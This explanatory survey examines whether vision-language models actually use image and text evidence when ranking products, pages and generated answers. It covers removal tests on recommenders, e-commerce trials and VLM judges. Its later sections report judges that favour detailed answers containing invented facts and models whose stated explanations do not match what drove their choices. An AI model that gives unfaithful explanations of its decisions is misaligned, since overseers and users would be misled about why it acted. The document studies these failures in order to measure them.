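# Whether vision-language models use their cross-modal knowledge faithfully when ranking multimodal items

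## How a vision-language model ranks items, and what faithful use of its knowledge means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes input in two modalities, images and text, and produces text, scores or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the input). Companies and researchers use VLMs to rank multimodal items, which are things described by an image, text or both, such as product listings, scanned pages or news photographs. A model can rank items correctly without using the relevant evidence. For the query "red jacket", it may rank a red jacket first because the photo shows that the jacket is red, or because that jacket came first in the model's input. A model uses its knowledge faithfully if its ranking changes with the relevant evidence in either modality and stays the same when only irrelevant features change.

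*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, often one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels; a language model that processes the words; and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use the image vectors. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common design, in which a small network called the projector converts the patch vectors into "visual tokens". These enter the language model in one sequence with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses this sequence to compute a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Many rankings come directly from these logits.

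### Retrievers, rerankers and where they work

Running a large model on every item in a big catalogue for every query would take too long, so search systems rank items in two stages. A retriever encodes the query and each item separately and ranks the items by the similarity of their vectors to the query's. The item vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them once and store them. A reranker then processes the query together with the top candidates and reorders those candidates.

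*Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a matched pair of such models in January 2026. The retriever compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The reranker takes the query and one item in a single prompt, so the query's words can interact with details of the item's image. This joint reading is slower but more precise. However, a reranker cannot bring back an item that the retriever missed, as Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence*. A system can therefore overlook the right item even when its reranker uses evidence well, so researchers have to test the two stages separately.

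Shopping is the most obvious use of this kind of ranking. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Similarity to Exact Match*, built a photo-search system for the Taobao shopping app. Two bottles can look almost the same although one holds 200 mL and the other 250 mL. A VLM with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore examines the customer's photo and chooses values for attributes such as brand and volume from lists in the catalogue. The system then compares these values with those of each product. During training, the engineers hid some of the listed values at random so that the model would rely more on the photo and less on keyword matching. With the full system, the share of top results that human raters judged to be exact matches rose by 5.54 percentage points, and transactions rose by 2.16% in an online trial. Sellers have money at stake in product rankings,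 and researchers have asked whether a VLM's ranking still follows its cross-modal knowledge when someone manipulates it.

In document search, the ranking often feeds another model. In the question-answering system of *Pix2Evidence* (2026), a VLM reranker scores each candidate against the question, and only the highest-scoring ones go to the model that writes the answer, so a poor ranking leaves that model with missing evidence. VLMs also judge answers about a picture, or the pictures themselves, by comparing them. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) mentions JEV-27B-VL, which its developers use to pick the better of two generated images and to order small batches of short videos for a recommendation feed.

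### Three ways to get a ranking

The simplest method is to prompt the model with the query and one candidate at a time and ask whether they match. The candidate's score is the probability that the next token is "yes" rather than "no", and the system sorts the candidates by score. Qwen3-VL-Reranker works this way. The prompts are independent, so they can run in parallel, but a score of 0.8 has to mean the same thing in every prompt. Yan and colleagues note that the calibration of these scores changes from one kind of collection to the next.

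Another method puts all candidates into one prompt and asks for a single choice. Liu and colleagues give up to 16 candidates the labels A to P and ask which one best matches the query. The model writes nothing. The system reads the logits of the label tokens and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(j) = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_j is the logit of candidate j's label and K is the number of candidates. With two candidates and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Because the probabilities always sum to one, a candidate's probability can rise merely because a rival's logit fell, and some candidate ranks first even when none of them fits.

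The single prompt can become long, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, 16 document pages took about 28,800 tokens. *When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking* (Cai, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by comparing two candidates at a time and ranking each by its number of wins, but 16 candidates then make 120 pairs.

The third format is a generated list, in which the model writes out the order itself. *Learning from Failures* (2026) prompts the model to reason in writing first, stating the criteria in the query and checking each candidate against them. The model then outputs an array that must contain every candidate's number exactly once, and a separate field that takes the value −1 if no candidate truly matches. A generated list can therefore come with reasons, unlike a yes/no score or a single choice read from one token. But the list alone carries no probabilities, so a tester who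 sees only the list will miss the effect of a photo edit that weakens an item without lowering its rank. The format also affects accuracy, even for the same model and candidates, so a result from one format may not hold for another.

### Scoring a ranking

Two measures recur in this research. Hit@1 is the share of queries for which the first-ranked item is correct. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives relevant items more credit the higher they rank. An item with relevance grade g at rank r contributes g / log2(r + 1), so an item of grade 1 contributes 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the sum of these contributions by the sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten items.

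Suppose a shop has five jackets, two of which match the query. If the model ranks them first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. For another query, the model ranks the two matching jackets second and third, so NDCG is 1.13/1.63 = 0.69. Over both queries, hit@1 is 0.5 and mean NDCG is 0.81. Some researchers, including Yan and colleagues, replace g with 2^g − 1. This gives more weight to the highest grades when there are several, but changes nothing when items are either relevant or irrelevant.

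Both measures depend only on the final order, so a high score is weak evidence that the model used the pictures. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that heavily corrupting the images reduced accuracy on vision-language benchmarks only slightly. When the researchers removed the object that a question asked about, the models often still answered confidently that it was there, presumably because the rest of the scene made it likely. These questions were about single images, not rankings, but a reranker could take the same shortcut. For example, it could treat a warm jacket as likely in a photo of a ski slope, whether or not the jacket is visible.

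### Having knowledge and using it

A VLM can draw on two sources, which *Hyperbolic and Evidence-Prioritized Experts for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls "input evidence" and "parametric memory". Input evidence is the content of the image patches and the text in the current prompt. Parametric memory is the patterns and world knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. Cross-modal knowledge is what a model can work out by relating images to text or to what it learned in training. For the query "jacket for heavy rain", a photo may show taped seams, and the model may have learned from text that taped seams keep water out. It needs both pieces of information to infer from the photo that the jacket suits the query.

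A vision-language model (VLM) can recognize a thing in a picture and know facts about it, but still fail to connect the two. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) found that VLMs recalled facts about a thing significantly less well when a picture showed it than when the text named it. A reranker may therefore miss a connection in a listing's photo that it would have made if the same information had been in the text.

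Evidence and memory can also disagree. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li et al.) illustrates failures in both directions. A model that sees a horse with the wrong number of legs may still answer "4", even when told to consider only the image. The same model may say that a watermelon's rind is usually red because the picture shows a red one, even when told to ignore the picture. For most rankings, the model should rely on the evidence, since a listing's photo shows the item on sale and memory supplies only what such items are usually like.

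A model can know something about an item without using it to rank the item. To test whether the model knows the jacket's colour, a researcher shows it the photo and asks. To test whether the model uses that knowledge, the researcher changes the photo and checks whether the ranking changes. A model may name the colour correctly and still order the listings by their titles.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why the second test is needed. The study used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited version in which the correct count was different, for example the number of an animal's legs. The question was the same for both. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures, so on those alone it would have seemed to count fairly well. But in 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after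 the edit.

Such an error can occur because the model never encoded the relevant detail or because it encoded the detail but did not use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) stress that the answer alone does not show which happened. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal activations, and applied it to questions about colour, material and shape. They estimate that the evidence was encoded but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones. The results still complicate the direct question, because a wrong reply does not prove that the information is missing from the model.

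### Three requirements

Faithful use of a model's knowledge in ranking has two requirements. One is sensitivity to relevant evidence. If a change in the picture or the text makes an item a better or worse match for the query, its score should rise or fall accordingly. Relevance depends on the query, so colour matters for "red jacket" but not for "waterproof jacket, size M".

The other requirement is invariance to irrelevant features, such as a photo's background, a rewording with the same meaning, or an item's place in the prompt. Two violations are common. An answer effect is the part of a choice caused by an option's label or position rather than by the item. A modality preference is a scoring advantage that candidates get for being text or for being images, regardless of their relevance.

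Researchers need to measure sensitivity and invariance separately, and *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Invariance error is the average change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the caption, and should be near zero. Sensitivity is how often the true caption scores higher than one in which the object, colour or number has been changed, with 0.5 expected by chance. A model that gave every caption the same score would have no invariance error but also no sensitivity. A model that scored captions at random would change its scores after both relevant and irrelevant edits.

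Improving one of the two can even damage the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) finds a trade-off between two kinds of failure in image classifiers. A classifier can change its output after a tiny edit that leaves the object the same, or keep its output after an edit that turns the object into something else. Making a classifier robust to the first kind of edit may therefore cause it to miss some edits of the second kind.

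The third requirement is that explanations be faithful, meaning that the stated reason is what actually led to the choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

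Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses an image-editing model to alter the visual details that an explanation names, for instance by replacing seagulls with pigeons, and checks whether the answer changes as it logically should if those details were the real reason for it.

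A model that ranks items well may still explain its rankings unfaithfully. *RFEval* (2026) gave reasoning models a line of argument that led to a wrong answer and checked whether they followed it. A model whose answer depends on its stated reasoning should then answer wrongly. Accuracy had no detectable relation to this kind of faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks. The test did not involve ranking, but the result is a reason to check a ranker's explanations separately, even when it scores well.

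### Two jackets

For the query "red jacket", a vision-language model might have to rank two listings with identical text. Listing 1, labeled A, has a photo of a red jacket, and listing 2, labeled B, has a photo of a blue one. If the model's logits are 2 for A and 1 for B, listing 1 gets a probability of 0.73 and listing 2 gets 0.27. The red jacket ranks first, so hit@1 for this query is 1.

Now a researcher swaps only the two photos, so that listing 1 shows the blue jacket. If the choice depends on the photos, the logits swap too, and the probability of listing 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.27. The researcher then restores the photos and swaps only the labels, so that listing 1 is called B. The jackets haven't changed, so the probability of listing 1 should stay at 0.73.

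A swap is a stricter test than recolouring one photo because it leaves the same colours present, so the model has to connect each colour with the right object. Changing one tin from red to blue removes red from the scene, which a model can notice without working out which object was red. The same reasoning appears in *CompoSET* (2026), an image-caption matching benchmark that contains both kinds of edit.

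In a choice between two options, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 1 here. Suppose that this difference is the sum of a part due to the photos and a part due to the labels. Three quite different models then give the same answer to the original prompt:

| What the choice rests on | Listing 1, original | Photos swapped | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
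| Labels only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Half photos, half labels | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that depends only on the labels fails both tests, because the relevant change has no effect and the irrelevant one reverses the order. In practice, a tester will probably find models closer to the mixed one, which is somewhat sensitive to the photos but also has a large answer effect. A smaller answer effect could shift the probabilities without changing which jacket comes first, so hit@1 would stay the same.

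A model can pass both swaps and still fall short of invariance. Suppose the researcher photographs the blue jacket in front of a red curtain and the red jacket's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.55. The model was responding at least partly to red anywhere in the picture, and the swaps didn't reveal this because the original photos had plain backgrounds.

The model's explanation of its choice must be checked separately. Suppose it writes that it chose listing 1 "because the jacket in the photo is red". If the choice rests only on the labels, this explanation is plausible but false, even though the jacket is red. The photo swap shows this, because the listing stays at 0.73 without the red jacket. A model whose choice does follow the photos might instead write that listing 1 has the better hood, although both texts describe the same hood. Its explanation would be unfaithful even though its ranking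 is sound. A model that wrote "I chose option A because it has the label A" could be giving a faithful explanation of a bad ranking.

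## Recommendations with the images or text removed

To test a whole ranking system rather than a single choice, researchers often remove the images or the text from every item and measure how far ranking quality falls. Much of this work is on recommenders, which rank items for a user without a query, mainly from what that user and others have bought. A few tests from 2025 and 2026 apply the same method to VLMs that take listings directly as input.

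### How a removal test works

The tester must replace the missing input with something. Zeros or another constant give every item the same vector, so the model can't use that input to distinguish items. Random noise contains nothing about an item's appearance, but if an item keeps the same noise vector throughout training, the model can use that vector as a second ID number. Substituting another item's photo keeps the input realistic and breaks only the link between the item and its picture. If Q is a measure such as NDCG@10, the relative loss is (Q with both modalities − Q after removal) / Q with both modalities.

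Results also depend on when the modality is removed. *Teach Multimodal Recommendation Model to See* (2026) reports results both for models trained with zeros in place of a modality and for models trained on all the data, with one modality masked only during ranking. Training without images shows how much images add to what a model can learn from the remaining data. Masking images only during ranking shows how much a trained model depends on them, but it can exaggerate the drop in performance because the model wasn't trained on blank images.

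### Three studies of recommenders

In August 2025, three groups of researchers tested recommenders that take precomputed embeddings. An image encoder such as ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, turns each photo into a fixed vector, and a text encoder does the same for each description. The recommender combines these vectors with others it learns from purchases and ratings.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, tested 14 multimodal recommendation models on Amazon's baby, sports and clothing products. They replaced the image vectors, the text vectors or both with constants or noise during both training and testing. With both replaced, NDCG@10 on baby products fell by 29.5% for FREEDOM, 31.7% for LGMRec and 43.0% for DRAGON. Replacing only the text lowered it by 28.0%, 18.4% and 22.2%, respectively. Replacing only the images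 made little difference to most of the 14 models, and one scored slightly higher on clothing.

Three models were exceptions, and all three build the image vectors into a graph that links users to items. On clothing, GRCN lost 13.6% without real images and LGMRec lost 11.6%, while MMGCN lost 4.9% to 10.4% across the three categories. A newer image encoder did not consistently make the other models more dependent on pictures. It raised GRCN's NDCG@10 by 1.7% to 3.2% but lowered DRAGON's by 11.1% on baby products.

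In *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?*, Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with content inputs do better because of the content or simply because they have more parameters. They gave four recommenders image vectors of the same length from three sources: plain Gaussian noise, noise with the same statistical properties as real embeddings, and ResNet-50. They used newer Amazon records for baby products, pet supplies and clothing, with up to 461,828 users, and measured Recall@20, the share of a user's held-out items that the model places in its top 20.

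In all three categories, VBPR, LATTICE and FREEDOM did better with real image features than with either kind of noise. The fourth model, BM3, did about equally well with all three inputs on pet supplies and clothing, and slightly better with real features on baby products. But its Recall@20 on clothing rose from 4.09% to 4.70% when Pomo and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 features with embeddings from Phi-3.5-vision, a small VLM prompted to describe each photo in five keywords. A model's weak response to one set of image features may therefore be partly due to the features.

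In *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 19 multimodal models on Amazon baby products, the Taobao shop and DY, a short-video platform, to find out when images and text improve recommendations. On baby products, UserKNN, a simple method that recommends what similar users chose, had a higher Recall@10 than nine of the 19 models. Eleven models did best with both images and text, but six of these were only slightly better than with text alone.

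On DY, only three of the 19 models did best with both text and images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that text matters more in shopping and images matter more in short video. Their results support the claim about shopping well, since text alone beat images alone in 17 of 19 models on baby products. The evidence for short video is thin, since images alone beat text alone in 11 of 19 models, and ten models did better with neither than with both.

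Content helped most where purchase data were scarce. The strongest multimodal model, MGCE, had its largest advantage over UserKNN among users with the fewest purchases. On baby products, its recall advantage grew from 15.10% for the top item to 34.23% for the top 100. Zhou and colleagues infer that content is more useful for finding candidates than for reranking them. But they varied only the length of the list and did not test a separate reranker, so their inference may not apply to a VLM that examines each candidate.

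### Where the three studies disagree

FREEDOM, BM3, VBPR and LATTICE appear in all three studies. The table compares the first three. The losses are for baby products with both modalities replaced or removed. The last column compares real image features with noise in all three categories that Pomo and colleagues used.

| Model | Ye and colleagues, change in NDCG@10 | Zhou and colleagues, change in Recall@10 | Pomo and colleagues, real image features against noise |
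|---|---|---|---|
| FREEDOM | −29.5% | −29.3% | Better |
| BM3 | +2.9% | −0.5% | Similar, slightly better on baby products |
| VBPR | +6.2% | −8.7% | Better |

The studies agree on FREEDOM, which depends on real content, and largely on BM3, which hardly notices when it is gone. They disagree about VBPR, one of the oldest and simplest of these models. VBPR adds a content term to a score based on purchases:

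s(u, i) = p_u · q_i + v_u · f_i

Here p_u and q_i are vectors that the model learns for user u and item i, f_i is the item's content vector after a learned transformation, and v_u represents the user's taste for such content. If f_i is zero, the second term disappears and VBPR becomes BPR, a recommender that uses only purchases. Ye and colleagues confirmed that VBPR then performs almost identically to BPR.

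Ye and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues got different results for VBPR on the same Amazon baby data, possibly because they handled the missing content differently. Zhou and colleagues removed the content input and VBPR got worse, whereas Ye and colleagues replaced it with noise and VBPR did not. VBPR may benefit from having the extra input, whatever it contains. Ye and colleagues found further signs of this when they strongly penalized large learned values. VBPR's recall fell to nearly zero, and feeding it large constant vectors restored normal performance. They warn that VBPR outperforming BPR does not prove that VBPR has learned anything from the content.

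Yet Pomo and colleagues found that VBPR performed better with real features than with noise. Their baby data had about three purchases or ratings per user, compared with about eight in the older set, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that content matters more when there is less history to learn from. Pomo and colleagues also searched 30 combinations of training settings for each configuration. Either difference could explain the result, but no experiment in the three studies separates their effects.

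The apparent conflict over images is easier to resolve, because images can be useful on their own and still be unnecessary when a model also has text. Ye and colleagues removed the images but kept the text, so a model could get much of the same information from the description. In Pomo and colleagues' noise test, the models had image features but no text, so they had no description to use when the picture was meaningless.

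### Why a small loss proves little

If an item's title includes "red jacket" and its photo shows a red jacket, both give the same evidence about colour. A model that used the photo properly can still rank the jacket first from the title alone, so a small loss in ranking performance when photos are removed does not by itself show that the model was ignoring them. Ye and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that the models "are not effectively 'seeing' the images".

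The numbers for FREEDOM in Zhou and colleagues' study show how much the order of removal matters. Recall@10 on baby products was 0.0443 with purchases only, 0.0501 with images added, 0.0622 with text added and 0.0627 with both. Images are worth 0.0058 when there is no text but only 0.0005 when there is. A Shapley value, which *Multimodal Generative Recommendation for Fusing Semantic and Collaborative Signals* (2026) uses to measure each modality's contribution, averages over the possible orders. With two modalities, the image's share is

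½ × (0.0501 − 0.0443) + ½ × (0.0627 − 0.0622) = 0.0032

and the text's share is 0.0153 by the same method. This gives a fairer account of how useful each modality is. It still doesn't show which of the two a model relies on when both contain the answer.

Researchers saw signs of this overlap long before VLMs. Lynch, Aryafar and Attenberg (2015), in *Images Don't Lie*, added image features to search ranking at the online marketplace Etsy. They used the combined model only for the 51.4% of 1,394 queries where it had done better in validation, and NDCG on those queries rose by an average of 1.7%. Ranking by images alone was 2.2% worse than the ordinary model, which used the listing's words and the past popularity of the item and shop. So the images contained much of the useful information, but adding them improved the ranking only slightly.

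Today the overlap can be deliberate. Running a large VLM on live traffic is expensive, as *VLM4Rec* (2026) notes, so some systems use one to turn photos into written descriptions beforehand. In *CaptionFuse* (2026), a VLM uses a photo and a requested change to write a caption describing the fashion item a shopper wants. Searching with the caption alone put the right product in the top ten for 23.3% of queries, and adding a small image component raised this by 1.5 percentage points. The caption already contains much of what the VLM saw in the photo, so the 1.5 points greatly understate the photo's value.

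A control can distinguish redundant evidence from evidence the model neglects. The researcher removes the evidence from the text only, for example by deleting "red" from a jacket's title. People should still be able to tell the colour from the photo, and the model should name it correctly when asked. The researcher then swaps the photo for one of a blue jacket. If the ranking changes, but did not when the title gave the colour, the photo was redundant with the text. If the ranking doesn't change, the model is not using the photo even when it is the only source of the colour. To test whether the model uses the text, the researcher does the reverse and removes the evidence from the picture.

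A large loss is also ambiguous, because the ranking may depend on the image without depending on evidence about the product. Recommenders learn from purchases, and a photo may help predict those because it looks professional or has an attractive background. Removing a modality also cannot show whether the model prefers one modality over another, because every item loses the same one.

### Models that read the listing

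Results from these recommenders may not carry over to VLM rerankers, which work quite differently. In the rerankers that *MIPR* (2026) tests, the prompt contains the shopper's reference photo and request with one product's photo and title, and the score comes from the model's "yes" and "no" logits. The model can therefore look for the detail the request mentions, whereas a recommender has one fixed vector for the whole photo. These rerankers receive no purchase history to make up for a missing photo, but they can fall back on what they learned in training about typical products.

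Ling, Du and colleagues (2025), in *EcomMMMU*, tested VLMs on eight shopping tasks, such as judging whether a product fits a query or could substitute for another. Most of the tasks are classification, not ranking. The models received the text alone, the text with the main product photo, or the text with all the photos, and the scores are accuracies:

| Model | All test cases: text | With main photo | With all photos | Cases where text falls short: text | With main photo |
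|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.488 | 0.551 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.261 |
| Phi-vision | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.163 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| Llava-interleave | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.333 | 0.226 | 0.227 |

The last two columns come close to the control. They cover 13,381 cases that at least six of eight text-only language models got wrong. If redundancy were the only reason photos added so little, photos should have helped more on these cases. They did help Claude 3.5, by 8.6 percentage points compared with 6.3 on all cases, but the other three models gained almost nothing. That lack of improvement is better evidence that models neglect photos than a small loss on ordinary listings.

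This evidence isn't conclusive, because a case can be hard for text-only models without the answer being in the photo. Ling and colleagues gave 50 of these cases to human annotators, who found the text insufficient in 84% of them but judged 33% too complex to resolve. The steep falls with all photos are also hard to interpret, because answers in an unusable format counted as wrong. When predicting whether a shopper would be interested in a product, the Qwen model gave unusable answers in 1,992 of 2,000 cases even with only the main photo. All four models are also well behind those of late 2026.

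More recent retrievers depend more clearly on pictures. *TRIAD* (November 2026) tests searches that combine a reference product with written conditions or a dialogue. When the researchers removed the reference photo but kept that product's text attributes, three strong models, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, lost between 0.043 and 0.132 in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant items near the top. Their scores fell in every combination of task and product domain. Some weaker models did better without the photo, but even they reached at most 58.2% of the best score with full input. Models that cannot run without an image received a plain grey one. The test removed the photo only from the query, so it shows that these models use the shopper's picture but does not show whether they use the pictures of the items they rank.

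The best comparison for photos of the ranked items comes from the US retailer Target. Zhang, Xu and Li (2026) trained one retriever on product titles and another on titles and photos in *Beyond Text*. Both started from CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and text in the same vector space. Adding photos raised NDCG for the top result by 4.86% when relevance was measured by shoppers' behaviour and by 2.36% when human annotators judged it.

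The gains were largest where photos would be expected to matter. On the behaviour measure, NDCG@10 rose by 0.023 for queries that name a colour, material or finish and by 0.013 for queries that name a brand. For "small gift bag yellow", the retriever with photos found yellow bags, while the text-only one returned red and navy ones. Extra parameters alone do not easily explain this pattern. However, Zhang and colleagues also gave the retriever with photos more training stages and a larger network, and they did not train a version with noise or swapped photos, so some of the overall gain may not come from the photos. Clothing was the only major category that did not gain in human-judged relevance, perhaps because many garments look alike.

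### Live tests in shops

A live A/B test shows a new system to some customers and the existing one to others. Several shops have reported gains from systems that use images, but these tests usually changed more than the images. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that click-through rose by 50% and the conversion rate by 14% in a trial at the Japanese marketplace Mercari. That trial compared a new image encoder with the existing model, so it shows the value of better image vectors, not of having images at all. *VL-CLIP* (2025) reports an 18.6% rise in click-through over the deployed model in a four-week trial at a large US retailer.

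Other trials changed the system even more. In *Semantic-enhanced Modality-asymmetric Retrieval for Online E-commerce Search* (2025), a retriever that uses text and images raised sales value by 0.285%, but it also added 1,000 candidates to each search. The system in *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026) raised transactions in Taobao's multimodal search by 27.04%. According to the report, the live figures evaluate the complete configuration, and the components are analysed only in offline tests. A trial at the Chinese shop JD, described in *MMRM* (2026), comes closer to testing added content. JD added multimodal embeddings to a ranking model that had relied on a single learned embedding table, and conversion rose by 0.35% in a week. But the new model also used these embeddings to model shoppers' behaviour separately for each task, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the images.

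Pinterest's *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) notes that a change in personalization can increase engagement while moving irrelevant content into the top positions. Pinterest therefore uses VLMs to grade the relevance of top results during its A/B tests. To isolate the effect of images, a shop would have to run the same ranker for two groups of customers and blank or swap the photos in the ranker's input for one group. Both groups would still see the real photos on the page.

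## Judges and reward models that rank answers about an image

Developers often use one VLM to grade the answers of another. The grading model, called a judge, receives an image, a question about it and two answers, and picks the better one. A reward model instead gives each answer a score, which ranks the higher-scoring answer first. Developers use these rankings to compare models, to choose which of several answers to show a user, and to train new models to write answers that score well.

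Choosing between two answers about an image ranks only two items, but it tests the use of images more cleanly than a product search does. A jacket's title often repeats what its photo shows, so it is hard to interpret what happens when the photo is removed. If the two answers are "four birds" and "five birds", a judge can't tell which is right without seeing the photo. It should get about half of such pairs right by guessing, unless good answers tend to be worded differently from bad ones.

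### How much the image adds to accuracy

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two benchmarks in which people had marked the better answer. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs from 14 datasets, covering tasks such as captioning, reading text and solving maths problems. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, chosen because several small models got them wrong. The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points.

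| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without image | With | Score | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
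| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

GPT-4o judged about 65% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs correctly without the images, and adding the images raised its accuracy by one percentage point. Two of the LLaVA models did slightly worse with the images. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that images can also make a verdict less stable without informing it. Before running the tests, Zou and colleagues corrected labels they considered wrong, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgement.

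### A preference for the more informative answer

An accuracy of 65% without the image means that the wording of the answers predicts which one people preferred. Zou and colleagues traced much of this to informativeness, the extent to which an answer adds explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer says that the picture does not show the name, while the other gives a name and falsely adds that it is inscribed on a bench. People chose the first answer, but the judge chose the second.

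To measure this, the researchers showed GPT-4o the question and both answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. Its choices matched those of human annotators on 91 and 94 of 100 sampled pairs from the two benchmarks. They then divided each benchmark according to whether people had preferred the more informative answer. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

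IB = accuracy when the more informative answer is better − accuracy when it is worse

For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias was 59.0 points. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs. If *a* is GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 68%, then

0.68*a* + 0.32(*a* − 59.0) = 66.45

so *a* is 85.3%, and accuracy on the misleading pairs is only 26.3%. A coin toss would do much better on those. If half of the pairs were misleading, overall accuracy would be (85.3 + 26.3)/2 = 55.8%, and when Zou and colleagues rebalanced the data in this way, the judges did score around 55%. Another comparison is just as unflattering. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would get 68% of the original pairs right, slightly more than GPT-4o.

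The other judges in this analysis had biases of over 50 points, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 40.6 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 31.6 on VL-RewardBench. Phi-4-multimodal, tested separately, stayed below 30.

The split also shows that a judge can use the image and still have a low image reliance score. In all the models, the image helped more on the misleading pairs than on the others, and removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Suppose the image raises accuracy by 12 points on the misleading 32% of pairs and lowers it by 4 points on the rest. The net gain is 0.32 × 12 − 0.68 × 4 = 1.1 points, about the same as GPT-4o's, even though the image changes many verdicts. Zou and colleagues' description of judges as "nearly blind to images" is too strong, because the judges did use the image, although it seldom outweighed the appeal of a detailed answer.

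Part of the bias may come from the instructions. Standard judging prompts list helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following instructions. The misleading pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as the two answers being closer in quality. Neither explanation easily accounts for an accuracy of 26%, since difficulty alone would leave a judge's accuracy near 50%.

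Informative answers tend to be longer, and text-only judges are well known to favor long answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when the longer answer is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, well below its informativeness bias. They also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordiness but no new information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench, so length explains some but not most of the bias. The remaining bias may be slightly overstated, because the padded answer was usually the less informative one and a judge may have marked it down for repetition.

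### Judges that rank against their own answer

When Zou and colleagues asked the park question directly, the same VLM replied that the picture contained no sign giving the name. As a judge, it still preferred the answer with the invented name. They show several such contradictions, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but ranks the answers as if it didn't. These examples don't show how often this happens.

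In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models as judges. They took a correct answer and changed a visual detail in it, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning fluent. Each model chose between the original and altered answers, and separately answered the question itself.

| Judge | Ranked correctly | Misranked, own answer also wrong | Misranked, own answer correct |
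|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

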